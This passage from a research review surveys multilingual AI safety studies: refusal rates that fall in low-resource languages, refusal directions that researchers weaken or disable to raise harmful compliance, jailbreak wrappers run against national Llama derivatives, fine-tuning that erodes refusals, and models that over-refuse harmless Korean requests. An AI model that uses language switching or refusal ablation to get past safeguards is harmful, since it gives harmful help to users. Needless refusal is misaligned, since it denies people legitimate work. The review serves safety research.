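Faruna also proposes a summary measure called Refusal Centroid Drift, which is meant to show how much of a model's English refusal behaviour disappears in another language:

drift = 1 − (refusal rate in the language ÷ refusal rate in English)

For Igala, this gives 1 − 35/90, or 0.61. The paper reports 0.55, the difference between the two rates, and its values for the other languages are also differences. Anyone comparing drift across models will need to check which calculation produced each figure.

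In *Lost in Translation?*, Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test covering five Indian languages. They combined 140 prompts that use tricks to get past refusals with 140 about harms such as fraud or hate speech. They machine-translated all 280, and student reviewers fluent in each language corrected the translations. The researchers then collected 5,040 answers from three open-weight models: GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-32B. The table gives the averages for the three models, and the last column is 100 minus the other two.

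| Language | Refused | Harmful answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.3% | 4.7% | 56.0% |
| Hindi | 43.8% | 6.1% | 50.1% |
| Marathi | 40.7% | 10.4% | 48.9% |
| Assamese | 29.9% | 10.2% | 59.9% |
| Kannada | 21.4% | 21.1% | 57.5% |
| Gujarati | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.0% |

The models were about as safe in Hindi as in English. In Kannada and Gujarati, they refused roughly half as often and gave harmful answers more than four times as often. These figures are averages, and the models differed widely. Llama 3 gave harmful answers to more than 45 percent of the requests in both languages, while GPT-OSS-20B refused over two-thirds of requests on average and rarely produced anything harmful.

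Shukla and colleagues argue that the answers in the last column are a further sign of safety breaking down outside English. In one of their examples, a question in Kannada about phishing drew a remark about the silk and sandalwood of Karnataka. But in their figures, such answers were as common in English as in Gujarati, and less common in Hindi. A likelier cause is the choice of prompts. Half the prompts came from a benchmark for models that also process images, and the researchers say these prompts mostly drew confused or irrelevant replies. The rise in harmful answers is better evidence of a language gap.

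### A counterexample in Korean

Researchers at Scale AI, an American data company, and the Korea AI Safety Institute found the opposite pattern in *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026). They tested 14 models on 1,235 tasks about weapons, political violence, crime and leaks of sensitive information. The models refused about 7 percentage points more often in Korean than in English.

The 670 tasks that mention particular institutions or places each have four versions, which combine English or Korean with American or Korean references. These versions are meant to separate the effect of the language from that of the setting. The other 565 tasks have no local references, so they need only an English and a Korean version.

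Each task has up to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the answer contains specific dangerous content. Three language models judged every answer by majority vote. Each answer received a risk score from 0 to 100, with refusals scoring 0. The most dangerous content counted three times as much as the least dangerous.

Switching from English to Korean lowered the risk score by about 10 points on average, and switching from American to Korean references lowered it by about 4. Refusals account for only part of this. When Lee and colleagues excluded refusals, the remaining Korean answers were still significantly less harmful for 12 of the 14 models.

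They considered two explanations:

- **Caution.** The models may treat Korean itself as a sign of risk. They also refused harmless requests more often in Korean, in some cases about twice as often, so at least part of the effect is over-refusal.
- **Prompt development.** Red-teamers had repeatedly revised the disguised prompts against American models such as GPT, Claude and Llama. A disguise that depends on exact wording may stop working in translation, which would make the Korean test easier to pass.

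To tell these explanations apart, the researchers removed the disguises from all 1,235 tasks, leaving plain requests of one or two sentences, and ran the test again. The models' lower compliance in Korean should persist if they were more cautious in that language, and disappear if the disguises had merely stopped working.

| Models | Compliance with plain harmful requests in Korean, compared with English |
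|---|---|
| Five closed models | 4.5 points lower |
| Five open-weight models | 6.0 points higher |
| HyperCLOVA X (Korean) | 15.0 points lower |
| Kanana 2 (Korean) | 7.1 points lower |
| K-EXAONE and Solar Open (Korean) | Nearly the same |

Both explanations seem partly right. The closed models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are more cautious in Korean. The open-weight models looked safer only when the prompts were disguised, and with plain requests they showed the usual drop in safety outside English.

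The open-weight result matters more for sovereign models, because national developers adapt models from families like the five tested (DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2, Llama 4, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3). Korean is in the second-highest of the six resource classes that Joshi and colleagues defined. If these models refuse less reliably in Korean, a developer working in a lower-resource language such as Lao or Igbo shouldn't assume that they will refuse reliably in that language.

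### Has the gap narrowed in the strongest models?

The gap between English and Korean has closed in several strong commercial models. Lee and colleagues tested a group that included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and on average these models complied less often in Korean than in English, even with plain requests. The broadest evidence for other languages comes from *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026). They sent Deng and colleagues' 315 prompts, in English and the nine other languages, to 16 commercial models. They tested 61 configurations, counting different settings of the same model separately, and collected 1.9 million answers.

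A simple failure rate doesn't show whether a model is weak everywhere or only in Swahili. To separate the causes, Zhang and colleagues borrowed a method from educational testing that estimates a pupil's ability and a question's difficulty at the same time. Their formula is:

P(safe answer) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

θ is the model's general tendency to answer safely, and δ adjusts it for the language. β is the difficulty of the prompt in English, γ is the general difficulty of the language, and τ is any extra difficulty of that prompt in that language. The factor α reflects how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones, and σ converts the result into a probability.

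The GPT and Claude models were generally less safe in other languages than in English. The GPT models often had their highest failure rates in Swahili or Javanese. But 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English: all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of the five of Claude. Grok's configurations gave unsafe answers to an average of 22.0 percent of the English prompts and 12.3 percent of the Bengali ones.

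The authors found that only 2.2 percent of Grok's answers showed that it hadn't understood the request, too few to explain why it looked safer in Bengali. They don't know the cause. Grok's non-reasoning configurations also had the lowest general safety of any tested, so their reversed gap has more to do with weak refusals in English than with strong ones elsewhere.

The two 2026 studies got different results for DeepSeek. Zhang and colleagues found it least safe in English, while in Lee and colleagues' test with plain requests it complied more often in Korean. The studies used different prompts and possibly different versions of DeepSeek. A developer building on one of these models can't rely on a single published test to predict how it will behave in the national language.

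Overall, safety has not obviously improved much since 2023. In Zhang and colleagues' test, failure rates for the GPT configurations ranged from 4.2 to 6.6 percent across the ten languages, while GPT-4 averaged 6.0 percent in the nine non-English languages in Deng and colleagues' test. The comparison is rough because the two teams judged answers differently and Zhang and colleagues included small, inexpensive models such as GPT-4o-mini. They also tested no language as poorly resourced as Igala, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released stronger models since.

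Yong, Ermis and colleagues looked at 24 top-ranked models whose developers had published a technical report. Twenty of them supported a wide range of languages, but the developers of only five reported multilingual safety training and red-teaming. There is therefore good evidence that the gap has narrowed for Korean in a few closed models, but not for most low-resource languages.

### What the gap depends on

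The amount of digital text in a language is the best single predictor of how well refusals hold, but an imperfect one. Zhang and colleagues counted the prompts that were harder for models to handle safely in a given language than in English, even after allowing for the language's general difficulty. These made up 44 percent of the prompts in Javanese and 34 percent in Swahili, compared with 17 to 27 percent in the other seven languages. Models were also less consistent in low-resource languages, sometimes refusing and sometimes answering the same request. Testers who send each prompt only once may miss such failures.

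Studies differ on which languages count as low-resource. Deng and colleagues class Bengali as low-resource because it makes up less than 0.1 percent of a large collection of web text, whereas Yong, Menghini and Bach class it as mid-resource. An average for "low-resource languages" can therefore depend a good deal on which languages a study includes.

In Zhang and colleagues' data, the prompts with the largest unexplained gaps often concerned theft, property crime or weapons, while prompts about discrimination tended to have smaller gaps. A model that refused one kind of harmful request generally refused the others too, so the choice of model probably matters more than the topic. Mistranslations and unfamiliar cultural references explain some of the worst cases.

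The effect of changing languages is harder to predict for disguised prompts. Shukla and colleagues found that harmful answers in the Indian languages rose more for disguised prompts than for undisguised ones, but Lee and colleagues found that translation into Korean made the disguises less effective. The Korean test used prompts that people had refined against American models, and the Indian test used smaller models. Either difference could explain the conflicting results.

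A model can also cause harm in ways other than failing to refuse. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor et al., 2026) reviews 50 studies and describes one in which a model answering in Hausa presented toxic local products as safe for people. A test made of translated English requests would probably miss this, because finding it requires knowing what people in northern Nigeria buy and use. The review also found fewer safety benchmarks for African languages than for the languages of other multilingual regions.

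That shortage is part of a wider shortage of safety research on languages other than English. Yong, Ermis and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 publications from the main computational linguistics conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024. Of those related to safety, 169 dealt only with English and 49 covered at least one other language. The gap between the two groups grew from 5 papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024, mostly because the field grew. The share covering other languages was about a quarter in both 2023 and 2024.

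Even Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared about a tenth as often as English. Most other languages appeared only in large multilingual comparisons, which rarely examine any one of them closely. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages. The review covers only one group of conferences and workshops and ends before the 2026 studies, so it probably misses some relevant work.

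Companies' own testing can be narrow too. Meta's report on Llama 3 gives red-teaming results for eight languages, six of them high-resource. Other developers have since adapted the model to Indonesian, which was not one of the eight.

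## Why do refusals fail to carry over to some languages?

When a model answers a harmful request in Hausa that it would refuse in English, it may have failed to interpret the request, interpreted the words without detecting the harm, or detected the harm and still not refused. The answer alone often doesn't show which of these happened, so several research groups have measured what happens inside the models.

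Studies mostly find that a model uses much the same refusal mechanism in every language where it refuses reliably, and that requests in the least-resourced languages often don't trigger it. The studies disagree about why this happens.

### The refusal direction

As a model reads a prompt, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its internal state, and recalculates that list at each of several dozen layers. Researchers record the state at one layer, near the end of the prompt, for a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

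r = (average state on harmful prompts) − (average state on harmless prompts)

Real states contain thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses two. If the average state is (5, 2) on harmful prompts and (1, 2) on harmless ones, then r = (4, 0). Only the first number distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones.

The subtraction picks up every difference between the two sets of prompts, including length or topic if the researchers haven't matched them. To check that a direction affects refusal, researchers weaken or strengthen it in a running model and measure the change in how often the model complies with harmful requests.

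### One mechanism for many languages

Earlier studies had mostly measured the refusal direction in English. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the measurement to 14 languages by machine-translating English prompts. They calculated each direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, and measured compliance on another 572 harmful prompts.

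Weakening the English direction made the models comply with more harmful requests in every language. Weakening directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai prompts had nearly the same effect, and compliance rose to around 90 percent or more in languages where the models normally refused. Strengthening a direction reduced compliance. With the English direction strengthened, Google's Gemma 2 complied with none of the harmful requests in most languages. Yoruba was the exception, with compliance falling only from 58 to 28 percent.

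Wang and colleagues also found that the refusal directions for different languages were roughly parallel. A model therefore seems to learn much the same way of refusing in German as in Thai, which helps explain why English safety tuning protects speakers of many languages with little safety data of their own.

The researchers argue that refusals can fail in some languages, even if the mechanism is shared, because models separate harmful prompts from harmless ones less clearly outside English, which weakens the refusal signal. They measured this separation with a silhouette score, which compares how close each prompt's state is to its own group and to the other group. A score near 1 means the groups are distinct, and a score near 0 means they overlap.

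| Language | Llama 3.1 8B: compliance | Llama 3.1 8B: separation | Gemma 2 9B: compliance | Gemma 2 9B: separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 | 0.4% | 0.31 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 | 1.4% | 0.29 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 | 4.5% | 0.28 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 | 3.1% | 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 | 56.6% | 0.23 |

English has the clearest separation in both models, as the explanation predicts. But in Llama, Yoruba scores better than German, even though the model complied with 83 percent of the harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5 percent in German. Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the third model, shows the same reversal. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a tight cluster, which raises the score even though the cluster lies close to the harmless prompts. If they are right, the score alone can't show why refusals fail in Yoruba.

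### Languages in which the model rarely refuses

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language among the 14, so the "universal" claim rested on a narrow sample. Ivanova repeated the measurements on a larger, 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Bashkir is a Turkic language of Russia with about 1.1 million native speakers, and Tajik is closely related to Persian.

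| Language | Resource class (0–5) | Harmful compliance | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 3 | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 2 | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 1 | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 1 | 92.0% | 0.065 |

In these results, separation falls almost exactly in step with refusals, which supports Wang and colleagues' explanation better than their own results did. The compliance rates probably overstate the danger because they include garbled answers.

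The English direction still had some effect in the weakest languages. When Ivanova strengthened it, compliance with harmful requests fell from 24 to 1 percent in Belarusian, from 88 to 41 percent in Bashkir and from 92 to 43 percent in Tajik. The model can evidently refuse many of these requests in Bashkir and Tajik, but the requests alone don't produce a strong enough signal.

Weakening a direction is harder to interpret in these languages, because compliance is already so high that it can't rise much. Ivanova corrects for this by dividing the rise by the largest rise possible:

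effect = (compliance after − compliance before) ÷ (1 − compliance before)

With the English direction, compliance on Bashkir prompts rose from 0.879 to 0.977. The effect is this rise divided by the initial refusal rate, or 0.098 ÷ 0.121 = 0.81, so the English direction accounted for about four-fifths of the refusals that the model still gave in Bashkir.

The same formula, applied to all of Ivanova's compliance rates, gives these effects:

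| Direction calculated from | On English | On Belarusian | On Bashkir | On Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Belarusian | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Bashkir | 0.0 | 0.3 | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| Tajik | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Ivanova concludes that directions from languages in which the model rarely refuses don't reliably change refusals in any language, including their own. This is likely because, when a model seldom refuses in a language such as Bashkir, the difference between its internal states on harmful and harmless prompts mostly reflects things other than refusal, such as topic.

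The Tajik direction does clearly contain some information about refusing, since it closed about 0.6 of the available gap in Belarusian, where compliance rose from 25 to 72 percent. The corrected figures for Bashkir and Tajik are very sensitive to noise. The −1.3 is so large because it divides a 15.7-point fall in compliance by an available gap of only 12.1 points, and the 0.1 for the Belarusian direction on Bashkir could easily be chance.

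The angle between two languages' refusal directions doesn't reliably show whether they affect behaviour in the same way. At layer 30, where Ivanova took the main measurements, the Bashkir direction is almost at right angles to the English one, which normally indicates that the two are unrelated. Yet the English direction still controlled most of the remaining refusals in Bashkir. When Ivanova checked every layer, the Bashkir signal lined up best with English at layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik signal at layers 20 to 25. A researcher who looks at only one layer could conclude that a signal is missing when it is at a different layer.

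These results all come from one model, tested with machine-translated prompts. Ivanova, who lacks native proficiency in any of the three added languages, used knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian to check the translations and was least confident about Bashkir.

### Four African languages

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) relied much more on native speakers. Its dataset, LoDNA, contains harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, each in a literal and a localised version. Native speakers corrected a machine translation to make the literal version, then rewrote it to make the localised one. Some prompts changed more than others. In a Swahili request for help opening a fake bank account, only the word for "fake" changed, from *bandia* to the more colloquial *feki*.

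The researchers compared the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in each language with the same difference in English, using models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their main measure is the retained component, the percentage of the English refusal direction that reappears in the other language:

retained component = (r_English · r_language) ÷ (r_English · r_English) × 100

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. In the invented example, the English direction was (4, 0). If the Hausa difference were (1, 3), the top of the fraction would be 4×1 + 0×3 = 4 and the bottom would be 4×4 + 0×0 = 16, so Hausa would retain 25 percent. Harmful and harmless prompts would still differ in Hausa, but mostly in a way unrelated to refusing in English.

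For literal Swahili prompts in Llama 3.1, the real figures are 4.73 ÷ 17.32, or 27 percent. For literal Hausa prompts in Qwen2.5, they are 3.03 ÷ 311.9, or 1 percent. The Swahili result is by far the highest of the twelve:

| Retained component, literal prompts | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
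| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

A negative figure means harmful prompts moved the model's state slightly away from the English refusal direction. Localising the prompts changed no result by more than about 3 points, and the literal and localised prompts in each language had nearly identical directions. For these models, the main problem is therefore the language itself, and local idiom makes only a small difference. Oppong and colleagues take the low figures as strong evidence against a universal representation of harm, at least in these four languages.

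The retained component is not enough to support that conclusion. The harmless prompts came from a different dataset in English than in the other languages, and the Twi ones came from a collection of translated sentences, so some of the mismatch could come from comparing different kinds of text. The measurements in the table also come from a single layer, the sixteenth, and Ivanova's results show how misleading a single layer can be. In Amharic, the models split the script into many small fragments, which probably distorts their internal states for reasons unrelated to refusal.

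A comparison with German or Chinese would have made the Hausa result much easier to interpret. If German, in which these models usually refuse, retained 60 percent of the English direction, then 1 percent for Hausa would be alarming. If German retained only 10 percent, the measure would be a poor guide to refusals. The researchers point out that no model of this size has had explicit safety tuning in an African language, so they had no African language to use as a control. A European or Asian language would have served.

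In a small check of the models' behaviour, Oppong and colleagues estimated the probability that a model would begin its answer with a standard refusal, such as "I'm sorry" or the Swahili "Samahani", and found an average of about 1 percent. This is consistent with refusals being weak in general, but it doesn't fit the differences between languages. Hausa had the highest probability, at 3.6 percent for literal prompts, and Swahili had only 0.2 percent, although Swahili retained more of the English direction on average. The list of phrases may partly explain this mismatch. Llama answered the bank account request with a statement in Swahili that it was unable to open accounts. The native-speaker reviewer considered this response safe, but a search for standard apologies might miss it.

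The two lines of work conflict less than their titles suggest. Wang and colleagues claim universality only for languages in which a model already refuses reliably, and they tested none of Oppong and colleagues' four languages. Ivanova's results fit both, since the mechanism worked well in Belarusian and poorly in Bashkir and Tajik. Ivanova's evidence on what drives refusals deserves more weight than LoDNA's, because changing a direction and counting the answers tests this more directly than comparing angles. LoDNA has the better prompts, and it shows that careful work by native speakers doesn't eliminate the problem.

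### Misunderstanding or failure to act?

Some refusals fail in low-resource languages because the model misinterprets the request. When asked in Twi for a joke that would upset people, Qwen2.5 replied in French that the question seemed to be in Wolof. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports that four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters correctly identified the goal of 99.2 percent of English requests, but only 10 to 48 percent in four lower-resource languages.

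Those models also gave harmful answers less often in the lower-resource languages, 52.7 percent of the time against 64.3 percent in English. The drop came from misunderstood or unusable answers, which rose from 8.2 to 22.0 percent, while refusals stayed at around 25 percent. In models with 27 to 31 billion parameters and in closed commercial ones, most of the non-harmful answers were real refusals in every language. Misunderstanding is therefore mainly a problem of small models, which national teams can also most easily afford to adapt.

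In other failures, the model detects the harm but does not refuse. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that a measure of harmfulness taken from high-resource languages still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones in lower-resource languages, even when the models seldom refused. This contradicts Wang and colleagues' view that poor separation is the main reason for the failures.

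The two findings may be compatible if refusing depends on a threshold. In an invented example, harmless English prompts score around 0 along the refusal direction, harmful ones score 10, and the model refuses anything above 6. If harmful Hausa prompts score 3 and harmless ones 0, a researcher can separate them perfectly, yet the model refuses none of them. The same paper found that prompts in lower-resource languages produced smaller movements along the direction. Strengthening the direction brought refusals back, and the lower-resource languages needed more strengthening. Ivanova's results for Bashkir and Tajik look similar.

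The two kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart, even in a single answer. Mistral refused to help find a buyer for stolen goods when asked in English, but agreed when asked in localised Swahili. In their main text, Oppong and colleagues present this as a case where the model clearly understood the request and still failed to refuse, but the native speaker who commented on the answer noted only a "limited understanding" of the prompt.

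### Too little text in pretraining

The simplest explanation for a weak signal is that the model saw too little of the language during pretraining to connect its words with the concepts that English safety tuning relies on. In Ivanova's data, compliance rates rise as a language's resource class falls, which fits this explanation.

Shen and colleagues favour this explanation too. They argue that the safety-tuning data can't be the cause, because the gap appeared even when they balanced the data across languages. Fine-tuning on a single low-resource language didn't help much either, even in that language.

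Shen and colleagues also tested more directly whether extra text in a language helps, using ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with additional pretraining on multilingual text. After the same safety tuning, ALMA gave harmful answers 68.2 percent of the time in low-resource languages, compared with 70.6 percent for ordinary Llama 2. In high-resource languages, the rate was 55.0 percent for ALMA and 57.4 percent for Llama 2. The rate was 2.4 points lower in both groups, so the gap between them didn't narrow, although Shen and colleagues present the result as evidence that more text helps. The extra text may have been too little to matter. Nobody seems to have run the decisive experiment, which would add a large amount of text in one language and hold the safety tuning constant.

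The amount of text available in a language doesn't fully explain how often refusals fail. In Wang and colleagues' test, Llama complied with 29.2 percent of harmful requests in Korean and 10.0 percent in Thai, although Korean has more digital resources. How much safety tuning the developer did in each language presumably matters as well.

### Reward models near chance

A second explanation is that reward models, which developers use to score answers during preference tuning, may judge answers poorly in low-resource languages. Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) reviewed 207 studies in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They argue that reward models choose the better of two answers only 49 to 50 percent of the time in these languages, which is no better than chance. If so, preference tuning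 in a language such as Hausa would reward good and bad answers at random, and no amount of it would teach the model to refuse.

The figure in Lucas and colleagues' review of 207 studies comes mainly from one experiment, in which Shen and colleagues trained a single reward model on machine-translated data. The model was right 63.3 percent of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4 percent in low-resource ones, and an added training technique raised these only to 65.9 and 49.9. A reward model that is wrong more than a third of the time in languages like English and Spanish isn't a good guide to what better ones can do. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that the figure needs independent replication, yet elsewhere they say it holds regardless of model size.

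They also cite *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), whose results are much less bleak. It tested reward models and general language models acting as judges in 23 languages other than English. Average accuracy ranged from 62.8 percent in Arabic to 68.7 percent in Portuguese. The best judge, GPT-4 Turbo, averaged 83.5 percent and stayed above 81 percent in every language. On safety questions, the ten best models scored about 6 points lower on average than in English. *CroCo* (2026) reports two newer judges that beat the earlier ones across the same languages.

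These results don't show that reward models work in Hausa or Igbo, because none of the 23 languages has so little data. There is good reason to expect reward models to do worse in those two languages, since nearly all open ones were trained on preference data in high-resource languages, as *Relic* (2025) points out. Judges get somewhat worse in moderately resourced languages, and one weak judge failed completely in the least-resourced ones.

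Lucas and colleagues say they would be wrong if, for example, a reward model trained only on high-resource languages did equally well on the low-resource part of M-RewardBench. That test would be too easy in practice, because the benchmark's lower-resource languages are ones like Indonesian and Hebrew.

Lucas and colleagues offer new evidence from English dialects, where translation can't be the problem. Twenty safety classifiers were right on 82.8 percent of items in standard American English and on an average of 67.1 percent across 50 dialects. After fine-tuning on dialect data, the overall gap shrank to 0.2 points or less, although the classifiers still missed more harmful content in six dialects. The near-disappearance of the overall gap seems more important than the remaining failures, which Lucas and colleagues emphasise, and it suggests that later training can fix much of the problem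 when suitable data exists.

Bad reward models better explain why attempts to fix the gap fail than why the gap exists. Even a completely random reward model couldn't account for the whole problem, because Shen and colleagues' supervised fine-tuning used no reward model and also helped less in low-resource languages. A model that received safety tuning only in English was never trained on reward scores for Hausa responses, so bad scores can't explain its failures to refuse in Hausa.

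### Weak links to shared safety pathways

Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, looked for the parts of a model that produce refusals. They compared English with nine other languages, including Chinese, Bengali, Swahili and Nepali, in three steps:

1. They scored each neuron, a single number within a layer, by how much it contributed to refusing harmful prompts, and set aside those that mattered just as much for ordinary requests.
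2. They linked neurons in neighbouring layers if the two tended to be active together on harmful prompts in particular, or if changing the first had an unusually large effect on the second. They call these links safety pathways.
3. They identified the pathways that each language shared with English.

To test whether the pathways mattered, the researchers disabled them and measured the attack success rate in the non-English languages. As a control, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen pathways.

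| Attack success rate, translated AdvBench prompts | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 31.4% | 32.5% |
| Random pathways disabled | 31.2% | 32.3% |
| Pathways shared with English disabled | 52.7% | 91.7% |

Disabling the shared pathways weakened refusals far more than disabling random ones, so the shared pathways play a part in refusing. Languages that shared more pathways with English were also safer to begin with. Miao and colleagues conclude that these pathways link languages, and that harmful requests in weaker languages often fail to activate them. They later target the same pathways in training.

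Oddly, disabling all of a language's safety pathways in Qwen3 raised the attack success rate to 82.7 percent, but disabling only the shared ones raised it even more. Pathways may therefore interact in ways that a simple picture of routes and bridges omits. The link between sharing and safety is also a correlation across nine languages. A language with a lot of training text would probably share more pathways with English and have more reliable refusals, even if neither caused the other.

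The pathway account describes the failure more than it competes with the other two explanations. It locates a weak connection inside the finished model, while scarce text and poor judges are possible reasons why a strong one never formed. Scarce text has the broadest support of the three, mostly from correlations. This explanation also gives national developers some hope, because they add text in their own language, although the added training may weaken the model's existing refusals.

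## Does adapting a model to a national language weaken its safety training?

Adapting a model to a national language often weakens its safety training. Researchers have repeatedly found that further training on harmless text makes a model more likely to answer harmful requests, and jailbreaks succeeded far more often against two national models derived from Meta's Llama 3 than against Meta's own version. But most of this evidence comes from English prompts. In the largest experiment that also tested models in the language of the new training data, refusals weakened in some models and strengthened in others.

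### Why harmless text can erode refusals

Training a model on new text adjusts its weights to make that text more probable. The weights that produce Thai sentences also produce refusals, so improving a model's Thai can disturb its refusals. Examples of refused requests in the new data would counteract this, but national-language datasets often contain few or none.

Developers run a second risk when they turn the adapted model back into an assistant. They retrain its chat behaviour on thousands of example conversations, and in nearly all of them the assistant does what the user asks rather than refusing.

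The finding goes back to a 2023 paper by Qi, Zeng and colleagues, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the chat version of Meta's Llama 2 on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used sets of ordinary instructions and answers. Before and after this training, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that got the worst grade.

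| Model and training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Qi and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The model may forget its earlier safety tuning, as neural networks often forget old tasks when they learn new ones. Training it to be helpful may also conflict with training it to be harmless. Their experiment doesn't separate the two. Larger weight changes at each step generally did more damage to safety, so developers have some control over the problem.

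Later studies have found the same effect with other models and data, and Lemofouet and colleagues describe one in which harmless text in a new language, even an artificial one, weakened a model's safety. The losses can be large. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports how often two versions of Llama 3 8B refused harmful requests before and after training on 7,473 school mathematics problems. The refusal rate fell from 60.6 to 16.2 percent in the version that had learned to refuse from a fixed refusal text, and from 67.7 to 34.2 percent in the version that had learned through a method called NEST. The way a model learns to refuse therefore seems to affect how much of that behavior it keeps after further training.

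Refusals may be fragile partly because they depend heavily on a few words. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) identified the 50 tokens that safety tuning had made most probable in Qwen2.5 7B's answers to harmful questions. The top ten include "I", "cannot" and "assistant". Making all 50 more probable cut the attack success rate from 33.5 to 0.5 percent, while boosting random tokens made little difference. Blocking the 50 raised the rate only to 41.5 percent, so the model had other ways to refuse.

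When the researchers trained the chat model on mathematics mixed with harmful examples, the probability of these tokens fell along with the model's safety. The ten tokens they list are all English. Thai or Welsh training text would contain very few of them, so training on it might also weaken English refusals, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Llama 3 and its Thai and Nordic derivatives

Chae and colleagues provide the best-known comparison of real national models with the model they came from. They chose ten harmful requests, two each on crime, abuse, hate speech, self-harm and sensitive history. They put each request into 75 ready-made jailbreak wordings from a tool called GPTFuzzer, which gave 750 answers per model, and also sent the ten requests without any disguise. These are the results for the small models:

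| Model | Developer | Plain requests answered | Disguised requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Meta, US | 0 of 10 | 15.6% |
| Typhoon-Llama3-8B | SCBX, Thailand | 1 of 10 | 34.0% |
| Nordic-Llama3-8B | AI Sweden | 5 of 10 | 70.8% |
| Qwen2-7B | Alibaba, China | 0 of 10 | 32.3% |
| Exaone3-7.8B | LG, South Korea | 1 of 10 | 36.5% |
| Ministral-8B | Mistral, France | 2 of 10 | 73.6% |

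The Thai model answered the disguised requests 2.2 times as often as Meta's model, and the Nordic model 4.5 times as often. Chae and colleagues summarise both as about two to three times, which understates the Nordic result. But a high rate doesn't by itself show that adaptation weakened a model's safety training. Ministral, which Mistral built itself, had the highest rate, and Alibaba's much larger Qwen2-72B answered 61.5 percent of the requests.

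It is also unclear whether the Thai and Nordic models had safety training to lose. Chae and colleagues compare them with Meta's chat model but describe them only as derived from Llama3-8B, which could mean the chat model or the base model. Either later training eroded the chat model's refusals, or the models started from the base model without those refusals and their developers taught them too few. Users face the same risk either way, but developers who start from the chat model need to protect its existing refusals, while those who start from the base model need to teach new ones.

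The test probably measures only how well the adapted models refuse in English, not in Thai or Norwegian. The paper's appendix lists the ten requests in English, and the authors don't mention translating them, although they describe in detail how they prepared their cultural questions in six languages.

Ten requests is also a very small sample, and 75 wordings of the same request are not independent tests. Two of the ten ask for essays defending colonialism and slavery, which some developers might reasonably allow. The difference between answering one plain request and answering none could easily be chance, but the Nordic model answered five, which is harder to attribute to chance. All the models date from 2024. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one attack method and that other methods might change the ranking.

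### Little cultural knowledge in return

Chae and colleagues also tested whether home-grown models know their countries much better, which might make weaker refusals acceptable. They used 787 multiple-choice questions from sources such as naturalisation tests, school exams and civil service exams. GPT-4o did better than the home-grown models in Korean, Thai and Norwegian, and Qwen2-72B led in Chinese.

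| Language of the questions | GPT-4o | Best home-grown model | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 98.1% | 95.2% (Mistral-123B) | 81.9% |
| Chinese | 81.7% | 85.3% (Qwen2-72B) | 45.9% |
| Korean | 87.6% | 71.7% (HyperClovaX) | 37.9% |
| Thai | 72.7% | 45.8% (Typhoon) | 47.1% |
| Norwegian | 95.0% | 61.4% (Nordic-Llama3) | 62.4% |

The Thai and Nordic models scored about 1 point below Llama3-8B, so adaptation produced no measurable gain on these questions. The Thai result is especially disappointing because Typhoon's developers had published the exam set that the questions came from. Qwen's lead in Chinese may overstate its ability, since those questions came from C-Eval, a public benchmark that Alibaba also uses to evaluate its models.

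Across all ten models, accuracy averaged 77.3 percent in the developer's home language and 65.0 percent in the others. With so few models, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.108), and the questions varied in difficulty between languages.

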